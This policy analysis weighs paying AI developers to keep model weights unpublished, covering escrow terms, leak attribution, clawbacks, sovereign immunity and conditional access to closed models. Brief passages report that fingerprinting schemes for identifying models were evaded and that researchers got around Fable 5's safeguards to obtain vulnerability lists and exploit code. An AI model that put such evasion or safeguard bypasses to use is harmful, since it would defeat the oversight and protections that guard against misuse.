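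The accords also set up the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal to settle financial disputes, as Shafaq News' *$24 billion frozen asset dispute blocks final US-Iran agreement* recounts. Iran put $1 billion into a security account to pay American claimants and promised to top it up whenever the balance fell below $500 million. The account worked much like a bond, and claimants collected more than $2 billion in awards. The money already on deposit was more reliable than the promise to add to it. Iran stopped topping up the account in late 1992 and did not resume when the tribunal ruled in 2000 that it had to.

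The second account was in Qatar. South Korean banks held about $6 billion that Iran had earned from oil. In September 2023 the United States agreed to let the money move to restricted accounts in Doha as part of a prisoner exchange. According to a State Department document quoted by Deccan Herald, the funds would be "available only for humanitarian trade". Iran let five Americans leave, and the money reached Qatar.

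Five days after Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, Deputy Treasury Secretary Wally Adeyemo told Democrats in Congress that the United States and Qatar had a "quiet understanding" not to move the money, according to *U.S., Qatar agree not to release $6 billion to Iran* (Chalfant, 2023). American officials said at the time that they had no evidence that Iran was directly involved in the attack.

The arrangement was a poor escrow because the payer could still stop the money, for a reason unrelated to the prisoners, after Iran had irreversibly done its part. Washington could argue that it had not broken its word, because it had told reporters before the transfer that it would be able to freeze the funds if necessary (Business Recorder, *US will have ability to freeze Iranian funds transferred to Qatar*, 2023).

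In 2026 the United States and Iran were again negotiating over the account. On June 29 an American official said the $6 billion would be released (Gambrell and Boak, *U.S. official says $6 billion in frozen Iranian assets will be released*, 2026). The next day a Qatari spokesperson said that none of it had reached Tehran, and The New Arab's *The story of Iran's $6 billion frozen in Qatar, explained amid uncertainty* (2026) adds that President Trump wanted Iran to spend it on American goods. American officials had also discussed deducting compensation for Gulf states. L'Orient Today reported that Iran's chief negotiator insisted that Iran's central bank should be able to buy any goods at any price. On November 10, Vedomosti's *Al Arabiya* (2026) reported that Washington was still considering whether to unfreeze up to $9 billion of Iranian assets if the two sides reached a deal.

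At a discount rate of 10 percent, a three-year delay removes about a quarter of a payment's value, even if the recipient eventually gets every dollar. A Chinese developer would probably discount money held for it in a Doha account by much more.

The 1981 account worked because it left little to decide, since its condition was a single event that everyone could see and a third country certified. In 2023 the United States kept control over each purchase, and Qatar described itself as a mediator that would carry out only what both governments agreed to. If the holder needs both sides' consent to release the money, the payer can default by withholding its consent.

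### Terms for an escrow over model weights

Suppose a fund backed by the United States wants a year's delay from a Chinese developer. These terms would avoid the main faults of the Qatar account:

| Term | A workable choice |
|---|---|
| Holder | A central bank or international institution in a country that neither side controls |
| Currency | Several currencies, so that no single government can block the whole sum |
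| Release dates | Most of the money at the end of the year, with some each quarter if the developer needs cash |
| Default rule | The holder pays on the date unless the payer has filed a claim and attached the published file |
| Evidence of breach | A laboratory compares the file with measurements it made of the withheld weights at signing |
| Arbitrator | A panel that both sides choose at signing, with 30 days to rule on a claim |
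| Interest | Stays in the account and goes to whoever receives the deposit |
| Forfeited money | Goes to a fund that repairs vulnerable software, not to the payer |

The default rule probably matters most. If the payer does nothing, the developer gets its money, so a payer that wants to stop a payment has to show that a model has been released. An unrelated war or an election would not be grounds for stopping it.

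Choosing who holds the money is difficult because banks settle most dollar payments through the United States, and even a foreign bank may refuse to pay if it fears American penalties. According to written testimony to the House Financial Services Committee (2023), Iran's oil money piled up abroad because banks in third countries were unwilling to deal with Iranian counterparties. The sanctions lawyer Jeremy Paner explains in Hughes Hubbard's *Jeremy Paner Explains Limits on Iran’s Access to Frozen Assets* that the location of the funds determines whether the law blocks them or only a bank's own policy does. A developer should therefore ask that the payer's government license the eventual payment before the deposit is made, and that the bank confirm in writing that it will pay.

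Even with a licence in place, a legislature can pass a law blocking access to the money. In October 2023 the Republican senators Mitch McConnell and Tom Cotton sought such a law to block Iran's access to the money in Qatar. Moving the deposit into euros would only change which governments could interfere. The European Union immobilised about €210 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022. Dividing the deposit among euros, yuan and Swiss francs would limit the loss from any one government's decision, but more governments could then cause a loss.

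Interest on $813 million at 5 percent is about $42 million a year. If the payer kept the interest, it would have to deposit the full $855 million at the start. The parties need to specify in the contract who gets the interest, because a dispute can keep the money in the account for years.

Sending forfeited money to a fund instead of back to the payer removes a reason for the payer to falsely claim a breach. The employers Arvan and Esfahani describe had the same temptation, since a false accusation would let them keep a worker's deposit. The payer would get no refund after a real breach, but a refund would not make the released weights private again.

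The contract also has to cover a release by somebody else. If another developer publishes an equivalent model after six months, the payer has nothing left to buy and will want its deposit back. But the developer that waited has lost the value of its own release. If it received only what a continuous flow would have paid it by then, $524 million in present value, it would be $476 million worse off than if it had published on the first day. A developer that anticipates this will ask for a higher price or for the full deposit, so the payer should settle who gets the deposit before signing.

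### When somebody uploads the weights

Publication is easy to detect but can be hard to attribute. An anonymous upload may result from a deliberate breach by the developer, a leak by an employee or partner, or theft by an outsider.

Experts can usually establish which model a published file contains. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), a survey of identification methods, describes fingerprinting methods that compare statistical properties of the weights. Some of these still work after someone reorders the weights. They typically work less well if someone has merged the model with another or used its answers to train a new one. The laboratory in the escrow contract could store these statistical measurements instead of the weights, so that there would be no extra copy to steal.

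A partner that runs a secret copy on its own servers is harder to catch, because the investigator can only send questions and examine the answers, and the partner can tamper with both. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) attacked ten fingerprinting schemes under these conditions. They evaded eight completely and the other two in 94 and 65 percent of attempts, while the model stayed useful to ordinary users.

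Even a perfect match identifies only the model. It doesn't show who uploaded the file.

Meta's LLaMA is the best-known case of leaked weights. On February 24, 2023, Meta began offering the weights to researchers who applied for access and accepted a noncommercial licence. A week later, a user of the forum 4chan posted a link to the whole package, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. Meta filed takedown requests, but other users had already put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, and one user soon ran a mid-sized version on a laptop.

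Futurism's *Loose Lips* reported that the leak probably came from someone who had received early access. The uploaded files apparently still contained a unique code meant for tracing leaks, but Analytics India Magazine saw no sign in the following days that Meta had acted on it. Meta's spokesperson defended the release strategy to CyberScoop and said that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process."

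Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley blamed Meta in a letter from the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), writing that the protections had been "seemingly minimal" and that Meta "should have known" the model would spread. They also pointed out that Meta's chief AI scientist had called open models key to its commercial success. Meta published the weights of the next version, Llama 2, that July.

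If Meta had been under contract to keep the weights closed, a rule that any release counts as a breach would have settled the matter quickly. If the contract had made Meta liable only for fault, arbitrators would have had to decide how careful a company must be when it sends its weights to many researchers, and whether Meta, which favoured openness, had wanted the leak to happen. Nothing public shows that it did. The tracing code would not have ruled that out, because a developer that puts a different code in each copy could upload a copy with somebody else's code in it.

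### Liability for any release or only for fault

The choice of rule changes the price considerably. The following year-end payments are for the same one-year delay, assuming that a theft leaves the developer with neither the payment nor any value from its model and that a disguised release brings in the full $1 billion.

| What makes the developer lose the payment | Year-end payment needed |
|---|---|
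| Any release, with no risk of theft | $855m |
| Any release, with a 5 percent chance of theft during the year | $913m |
| Any release, with a 25 percent chance of theft during the year | $1,224m |
| Only a release for which the payer can prove fault, with a 50 percent chance of proof | $1,710m |

In this example, the payer pays far more if the developer is liable only for releases that are its fault than if it is liable for any release. Liability for any release means the payer must compensate the developer for the risk of losing everything to a thief. If liability depends on fault, the payer must instead deter a developer that might publish the weights in secret, blame a hacker and still have an even chance of collecting.

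However, a disguised release may be worth much less to a developer than an open one. Moonshot published K3 partly so that other companies would host it, and a cloud company would hesitate to host a file with no licence. If a disguised release brought the developer less than about $613 million, a payment of $855 million would deter it even under the fault rule. A state that wanted the capability to spread would lose little by disguising the release, so a payer has more reason to insist on liability for any release when dealing with a state than with a developer.

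Liability for any release also gives the developer a strong reason to guard its weights. But it may encourage theft by the developer's enemies, such as a rival, because publishing the stolen weights would cost the developer $855 million. A developer with weak security might refuse such a contract, or demand so much that the payer refuses.

Using different rules for escrow payments and bonds looks better than using one rule for both. Escrow payments would stop after any release, whoever caused it, because the payer would have nothing left to buy. The developer would lose its bond only if it had published the weights itself or had failed to take precautions listed in the contract. These precautions should include giving no outsider a copy. The research organisation RAND counted one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two. LLaMA probably leaked through an early recipient, as did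 a Mistral model that an anonymous user posted on Hugging Face in 2024 as miqu-1-70b.

### Why deletion and notice do not end the release option

A developer might offer to delete the weights, or hand them to a custodian, in return for a single payment. It would lose the ability to release them only if no other copy existed, and *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that proving this to other states could be infeasible even when it is true. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte and fit on a pocket-sized drive. Developers also save intermediate versions during training and keep backups, and any of these could be with a partner or at an employee's home.

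The payer can't tell whether a developer has deleted its last copy of the weights or hidden one, so the payments would have to continue as if a copy still existed. An honest developer would lose something valuable by deleting its last copy, while a dishonest one would only have to hide its copy. Deletion still helps against theft because it leaves thieves fewer servers to break into, and a developer loses little by deleting a model that is no longer in service.

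Ruling out hidden copies would require monitoring that started before the training run, on hardware that the developer could not secretly copy from. Barnett prefers to restrict training for a similar reason. A leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips to train but only a few to run, so governments have far fewer places to watch before the model exists than afterwards.

Notice periods have the same weakness. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends that a state give four months' notice before leaving an agreement to limit AI development. If a country outside the agreement started building a large AI data centre, Finke reasons, members could give notice and still leave in time to stay ahead, because the fastest such construction so far took about four months. About 28 percent of the 86 international agreements that other researchers had examined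 had notice periods shorter than four months.

Four months is enough in Finke's case because the outsider can't train its model before the data centre exists. A developer that already has the weights has nothing to build, so, as with 60 days' warning, it needs another reason to wait. Waiting four months would cost it about $391 million of a $1 billion gain that halves every six months. A bond of that size would be enough, provided the holder kept it until the notice expired.

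States have also evaded notice periods when only their word was at stake. North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice, and suspended the withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. In January 2003 it revived the old notice and claimed it needed to wait only one more day. Many governments still do not accept that withdrawal as valid, but their objections did not delay North Korea's bomb.

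### What clawbacks have recovered

The United States has a fairly long record of trying to recover executive pay. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires chief executives and finance chiefs to repay a year's bonuses and profits from share sales if misconduct forces their company to correct its accounts. Only the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can enforce this, and it reached its first settlement with an individual more than five years later, in December 2007. William McGuire, the former head of the insurer UnitedHealth, gave up about $468 million, part of it in unexercised share options.

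The SEC has also used the law against executives who were not at fault. In 2009 it sued Maynard Jenkins, the former chief executive of CSK Auto, for more than $4 million without accusing him of taking part in the company's accounting fraud. Jenkins settled for $2.8 million in 2011. If the expected recovery were 70 percent, the lump sum in the $1 billion example would have to be $1.43 billion, before allowing for the two-year wait. A newer SEC rule, which has applied to listed companies' pay policies since December 2023, also requires no proof of fault, but it covers only the pay an executive would not have received if the accounts had been correct.

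Companies find it much easier to cancel pay they still control than to recover pay they have already handed over. After Wells Fargo staff opened millions of accounts that customers had not asked for, the bank's board took about $135 million from two senior executives in 2016 and 2017. Only $28 million of this was pay that one of them had already received. The rest was unvested shares and unexercised options.

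British regulators require banks to defer much of their senior staff's bonuses. Cancelling an unpaid award is called malus, and recovering a paid one is called clawback. Malus is far more common. In 2023 Barclays withheld £17.8 million from its former chief executive Jes Staley after the financial regulator moved to ban him from senior jobs in the industry. Nearly all of it was money Barclays had not yet paid him.

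These cases don't give a reliable average for ρ, since companies publicise large recoveries and may quietly abandon claims they expect to lose. Recovering money from executives is also easier than recovering it from a foreign developer, because executives usually live in the same country as their employer and own houses and shares that a court can seize. A start-up might spend the payer's money on computing within weeks, and a clawback, like Ecuador's Yasuní certificates, would then depend on whether the recipient could still repay.

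### Collecting from a state

Sovereign immunity makes recovery from a government harder still, because one country's courts generally can't hear a claim against another state without its consent. Most countries make an exception for commercial dealings, and a state can waive its immunity in a contract. Even if a claimant wins, a separate immunity protects much of the state's property from seizure, including embassies, warships and usually central bank reserves.

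Arbitration avoids the first problem because more than 170 countries, including China and the United States, have joined the New York Convention of 1958, which obliges their courts to enforce foreign arbitration awards. The exceptions include conflict with local public policy, which a Chinese court could use to protect a developer that had released weights with Beijing's approval. A claimant against a state still has to find property that isn't protected by immunity.

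In 2014 a tribunal in The Hague ordered Russia to pay $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos. Russia fought the award through the Dutch courts until October 2025, when the Supreme Court rejected its last appeal. By then the shareholders had collected only a tiny fraction of the award. If a payer expected to recover so little from Beijing, ρ would be close to zero, and no initial lump sum would be large enough.

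The same immunity protects a government that owes money for restraint. If the US Treasury never paid a Chinese company the $855 million it had waited a year for, the company could not simply seize American property in Shanghai. Deposits avoid much of this problem because an arbitration panel can instruct the holder to pay, so nobody needs to search for assets. But a state might well refuse to place a large bond under foreign control, especially after Iran's and Russia's assets were frozen abroad.

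Argentina stopped paying its bonds in 2001, and an American investment fund, NML Capital, pursued it for years. In 2012 the fund persuaded a court in Ghana to detain an Argentine naval training ship, but an international tribunal ordered the ship's release within weeks because warships are immune. A New York court then barred Argentina from paying its other bondholders unless it also paid NML and the other holdouts. This gave the holdouts a way to obstruct Argentina's foreign borrowing, and in 2016 a new government that wanted to borrow abroad again agreed to pay NML and three other funds about $4.65 billion.

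## Withholding each new generation of models

A payer could have leverage over a developer or state, as NML had over Argentina, if it controlled something the other side would keep wanting. Access to leading closed AI models is probably the best candidate.

Under such a deal, the developer or state would get hosted access to each new closed model as long as it kept its own weights unpublished. If it published them, the provider would close its accounts and withhold the next model. The payer would have no money to recover, because it would have supplied only hosted access until then. New closed models come out every few months, so both sides could review the terms at each release.

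Access would be new for a Chinese developer. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) lists China among the countries that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic excluded from their websites and APIs in January 2025. Some users in excluded countries presumably get access through resellers or foreign subsidiaries, and a holdout that could do the same would lose less when the provider cut it off.

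Access isn't free for the payer either. The policy writer Anton Leicht argues in *Cut Off* that running a frontier model takes so much computing power that providers repeatedly run short. A provider can't sell the capacity it gives to a holdout, so a government payer would have to buy that capacity or persuade the company to give it up.

### Access and cash in the $1 billion example

The developer in the running example has a release gain of $1 billion that halves every six months, so the minimum flow starts at $1.49 billion a year. Suppose access to closed models is worth $600 million a year to it. At first, the payer has to cover a shortfall of about $886 million a year, or $74 million a month, in cash. After about eight months, the minimum flow falls below $600 million a year and access alone is enough. The cash has a present value of about $242 million, compared with $1 billion if the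 payer used only cash.

A developer wants cash in the early months because it doubts that the payer will maintain its access. If it were certain of keeping that access for at least 20 months, waiting would be worth as much to it as publishing on the first day, and it would not need the cash.

The arrangement is less favourable once the developer's later models are included. If the developer produces two new models a year, withholding their weights costs about $2 billion a year. Access worth $600 million covers less than a third of that, even if the provider always renews it.

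### How far the alternatives trail

The $600 million figure is invented. The real value of access depends on how much better the withheld model is than the best alternative the holdout could use. For a company near the frontier, that alternative may be its own model.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking skills, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from novice to expert level. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older.

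The longer estimate comes from a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. AISI also made no special effort to get the best possible performance from the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

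Other measurements of cyber skills are similar. Epoch AI, a research group, found in October that the best open model, GLM-5.3, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier (Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for cyber tasks at its release but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* mentions two security evaluations in which Chinese systems had already caught up, but that conclusion is probably too strong, because AISI, CAISI and Epoch all found a clear gap.

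The gap in general ability is shorter. Epoch AI put it at an average of four months for the first part of 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the date on which each open model's weights became public and looked back to the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as well:

| Open model | Days behind at release |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
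| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

These figures don't show a steady trend, and they leave out closed models that companies were still using only internally. They do suggest that Moonshot would gain little from a closed model one generation old, which a cautious payer might prefer to offer. On December 3, Moonshot's K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1 in general ability by this measure, while Fable 5.2 led the closed models.

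A short lag can still matter a great deal for some tasks. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two new OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, had broken into its hardest simulated network in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed in every attempt. A government that wanted to test its own power grid would presumably pay a lot more for the newer models.

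A start-up that mainly wants help with programming would pay less. In August 2026, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and K3 could do many of the coding and agentic tasks that had brought Anthropic more than $65 billion in annualised revenue. The payer therefore has an awkward choice, because the capabilities that open models don't yet match are often the ones it would least like to share with a rival state.

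Hosted use also has a drawback for customers who want secrecy. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so it can investigate misuse, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A Chinese ministry or a developer working on a competing model might hesitate to leave a month of its questions on an American company's servers.

Access is also worth least to a developer that has just finished a new model, which is when it has the most to gain from publishing. K3.1 Pro trailed by 64 days when Moonshot published it and by 93 days a month later, because no better open model had appeared in the meantime. If the value of access is proportional to the lag, it rose by about 45 percent for Moonshot over those 29 days, while a release gain that halves every six months would have fallen by about 10 percent. The payer should therefore concentrate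 its cash in the first months after a model is finished.

### How long the payments would have to last

If open models keep trailing by four to seven months on cyber tasks, a payer that bought restraint over a model at the closed frontier would have to pay for about that long, until somebody else published its equal:

| Months until an equal open model appears | Minimum total for restraint | Value of access over that time | Cash needed |
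|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $391m | $197m | $194m |
| 7 | $580m | $340m | $240m |

All the amounts are present values to the developer, which can still publish a somewhat outdated model at the end. But a developer that expected a rival's release to make its own worthless would want close to the full $1 billion in every row. It would be in the same position as a company facing an announced ban.

Most holdouts are some way behind the frontier, so getting one of them to withhold its weights gains less time. On December 3, Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind the closed frontier and K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. If every Chinese developer had withheld its weights and Amazon had still published, open models would have trailed by at most 177 days. The payer would have gained at most 84 days, at a cost of at least about $290 million for each developer with a model like the one in the example.

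The estimates of lag depend on how soon somebody publishes, so they couldn't be used to predict how long payments had to last if Amazon and everyone else had also held back. In that case, the payer would have to continue until defences had improved or the model had lost nearly all its value to its owner.

How quickly that happens depends on how soon customers abandon a model once a better one exists. Release dates give only a rough idea. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, and by Raschka's dates Fable 5.1 followed 12 weeks later. Moonshot replaced K3 after about a hundred days. A business that has built its product around one model may well keep using it after its successor comes out, so three months is best treated as a low guess for the half-life of the release gain.

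The choice of half-life makes a large difference to the cash that a payer has to add to access worth $600 million a year:

| Half-life of the release gain | Minimum flow at the start | Months of cash payments | Present value of the cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $2.87bn a year | 6.8 | $473m |
| 6 months | $1.49bn a year | 7.9 | $242m |
| 12 months | $0.79bn a year | 4.8 | $37m |

If customers keep using an older model for a year or more, access covers nearly the whole price of withholding its weights. A model that will be outdated by the next quarter requires a large amount of cash at once.

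### The access restrictions of 2026

In 2026 the US government and American developers repeatedly cut and restored access to leading models. These events show how a provider withdraws access in practice and how customers react. Nobody made access conditional on withholding weights, though, so the events can't show whether such an offer would work.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic gives its Mythos model only to selected companies and agencies, so that they can repair their software |
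| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners |
| June 12 | The US government orders Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic suspends them for everyone |
| June 26 | The government lets more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | The government lifts the controls, and Fable 5 returns worldwide the next day |

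The government acted after it learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the method produced a list of software flaws and, in one case, code to exploit a flaw, and that weaker models could do the same. The order gave no details of the government's concern.

It arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, and Anthropic announced the suspension the same day. Hosted access is therefore about as easy to withdraw as a payer could want, since no court has to approve the withdrawal and nobody has to find the holdout's bank account.

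Selective withdrawal turned out to be much harder. The order covered only foreigners, including those on Anthropic's staff, but the company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it had to shut out Americans as well. A contract with one developer would be easier to enforce, since the provider could close that company's accounts. If the holdout were a state, the provider would have to identify its agencies, its companies and anyone buying on their behalf.

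The US government restored access in return for promises from Anthropic rather than from its customers. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported method more than 99 percent of the time but also stops more harmless requests. It also offered the government earlier access to new models, more computing power for joint research and quicker warnings about misuse. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) cites a letter in which the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, tied the decision to the company's commitments on security risks.

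This is some evidence that a government can get concessions by withholding access to something valuable. But Anthropic had unusually strong reasons to settle. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would worry about a company whose products the government could switch off (Bove 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). A Chinese developer that lost access to Fable would still have its own model to sell.

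### How allies and companies responded

The European Union probably had the most reason of any customer to feel badly treated. Anthropic offered it access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the order ended the offer within days (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026), though the EU had done nothing to cause this.

On July 1 a European Commission spokesperson responded that the EU looked forward to intensifying its talks with Anthropic and had an OpenAI cyber model to use in the meantime (Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*). The spokesperson added that European legislation was "not up for negotiation". So the EU clearly valued access, but not enough to give up its own rules for it. A state that regards open models as part of its industrial policy might likewise refuse to give them up in exchange for access.

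Others talked about reducing their dependence. An executive at Cohere, a Canadian AI company, told Axios that governments were concluding they should work with American technology where they could and "build around what we can't". The United Arab Emirates' assistant foreign minister wanted trusted partners to help design the controls.

American companies and investors disliked the unpredictability of the restrictions more than the idea of control. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, warned that restrictions endangered the country's lead over China. The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called them "hugely bearish" for AI companies. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, said he supported clear regulation but found it hard to build when the rules kept changing.

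Axios also reported a surge in the use of open Chinese models on OpenRouter, a service that sends customers' requests to many models. It attributed the surge to customers trying to cut costs, so the restrictions may not have caused it. Eighteen days was also too short for most customers to rebuild their systems. A permanent cut-off, or a third or fourth temporary one, could easily produce a larger shift.

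In the example, an 18-day interruption would directly cost a holdout only about $30 million worth of access. The greater danger is that the holdout wouldn't know at first whether the interruption was temporary or permanent. If it assumed it was permanent, it might publish its weights, and the government could not undo that by restoring access.

Suppose the developer believes that Washington might at any time end its access for good, for reasons unrelated to its conduct, and plans to publish its weights if that happens. Access worth $600 million a year is then enough without cash only if the developer expects it to last more than about 14 months on average. Washington intervened twice in June alone, counting its request that OpenAI limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Both measures were temporary, but the commerce department kept its power to withdraw access again.

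A contract could reduce this risk by replacing lost access with money. If access stopped while the holdout was still complying, an escrow account outside the United States could begin paying the full minimum flow the next day. Eighteen days of payments would cost at most about $73 million in the example, which is small compared with the harm an unintended release could do. The holdout would need the same protection if the provider raised its prices, retired the model or ran short of computers.

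### Proposals for conditional access

Dennis and colleagues discuss conditional access as one kind of international benefit sharing. Countries at the frontier could share money, computing power or access to models on the condition that recipients join AI safety agreements. They cite Cullen O'Keefe's proposal for an arrangement like Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. Members would commit to developing AI safely and to keeping high-risk models away from non-member countries.

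Such a coalition would be more useful for recruiting states that don't yet have a frontier model than for restraining a state that does. A country with no developer of its own would give up little by promising not to publish weights, and would gain a lot from access to the best closed model. China would give up a lot and gain little. The coalition could still help by keeping other countries from becoming holdouts.

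Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) sets out terms for American allies. They would know in advance which capabilities they would receive, when Washington could restrict access, and how it would protect them from abrupt withdrawal. In return, they would accept common security standards, report incidents and limit onward transfer. Washington would reserve withdrawal for emergencies rather than use it as a routine bargaining tool. A deal over weights would need an exception to this rule, because the holdout must expect to lose access if it publishes, but a narrower exception would be more reassuring.

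None of this would matter much if the provider's government ignored it. Dennis and colleagues argue that recipients have reason to doubt promises of shared benefits, since only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the UN's target for foreign aid in 2023. They also warn that a powerful state could restrict technology that would otherwise spread through the market, then demand concessions for easing the restrictions. After June, a holdout might reasonably suspect the US government of doing this, even if it had acted only out of concern for security.

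Leicht proposes a more concrete way to make the promise believable. An allied country would offer an American cloud company cheap electricity for a data centre in return for guaranteed access to frontier models. If the company broke its word, the country could cut the power, leaving the company with an expensive data centre it couldn't run. If the US government ordered the company to end that access, it would anger American firms with money at stake.

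The data centre works like a bond that the payer's side deposits. It could suit a Gulf state with plenty of energy. It is hard to imagine in China, because neither government would be likely to let an American company run its best models there, and the company would worry about theft of the weights. A Chinese holdout would probably have to rely on cash in escrow instead.

### Training the next model on the closed one

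A holdout can also use access to improve the model it might later release, by collecting a stronger model's answers and training its own model on them, which is called distillation. Leicht cites reports that developers six to nine months behind the frontier, such as DeepSeek, owe part of their success to distillation, and that it requires more or less unrestricted use of an API. Paying a holdout in access could give it that level of use.

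Distillation affects the payer's costs by changing how much the developer would gain from releasing its next model. With two new models a year, each extra $100 million of gain per model adds about $200 million a year to the price of restraint. Access worth $600 million a year would therefore be self-defeating if it raised the gain from each new model by more than about $300 million. It isn't clear how much a leading developer could gain from distillation, since Leicht's account relies on reports rather than measurements of the effect.

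The danger is greatest towards the end of a deal. A developer could comply for a year while it gathered answers from two or three generations of closed models, and then release the weights of a new model trained on those answers. The developer would lose its access, but everyone who downloaded the weights would have part of what the provider had been withholding.

The provider can limit distillation by offering a chatbot or coding tool instead of an API, capping requests, and watching for suspicious patterns. Leicht reports that many employees of frontier developers think better monitoring could fix the problem. But each limit makes the access less useful to honest customers, and a developer might not give up a $1 billion release in exchange for access to a slow chatbot.

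A clause against training on the answers would be hard to enforce, because the payer would have to inspect the developer's training data. If the payer could end access on mere suspicion of distillation, it would also have an easy excuse for ending the deal. It might do better to accept that some distillation will happen, and to offer access mainly to holdouts that are too far behind, or have too little computing power, to turn the answers into a model worth releasing. But paying those holdouts not to release their weights also gains the least time.

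Better access can also encourage a rival to compete harder. Dennis and colleagues cite theoretical work by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe in which sharing technology narrows the gap between two competitors, and the one behind joins a race it would otherwise have considered hopeless. The payer would then be helping to create the model it later had to pay the holdout not to publish.

### When the lead shrinks

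A release by one holdout makes access less valuable to those who joined the agreement. Suppose a government with no frontier model has agreed to prevent releases at home in return for access to a closed model, and the best open alternative is six months behind that model. If Moonshot then publishes a model that is two months behind, the government can download most of what it was receiving. If the value of access is proportional to the gap, that value falls by two thirds.

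Publication affects Moonshot differently, because it already had the model. Releasing its own model doesn't reduce what Moonshot would gain from using Fable, so it has as much to lose from being cut off after publication as before. By then the threat has failed to prevent the release, and the payer has to cut off Moonshot's access if it wants other holdouts to believe its next threat.

The provider's government can also shrink the lead by accident. In an executive order of June 2, it asked developers to submit new models for testing 30 days before release. If such a review had delayed Fable 5.1 by a further 30 days, the public gap when Moonshot published K3.1 Pro would have been 34 days instead of 64, unless the delay had also slowed Moonshot. The payer could compensate by giving the holdout access during the review, but that would mean sharing a model with a foreign developer before the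 government had decided whether it was safe.

If a holdout caught up completely, access would give it only some spare computing capacity, and the payer would have to pay the whole initial flow of $1.49 billion a year in cash. The payer might have to pay more, because a model that matched the best closed ones would probably attract more users on release than one two months behind.

Progress could also stall, leaving the provider with no next generation to withhold. At the recent pace, other developers would then match its current model within months. But the holdout's model would also stop going out of date, so the minimum flow in the example would fall to $100 million a year, the interest on $1 billion. The payer could no longer offer access instead of money, so it would have to pay that amount every year for as long as a release could still do harm.
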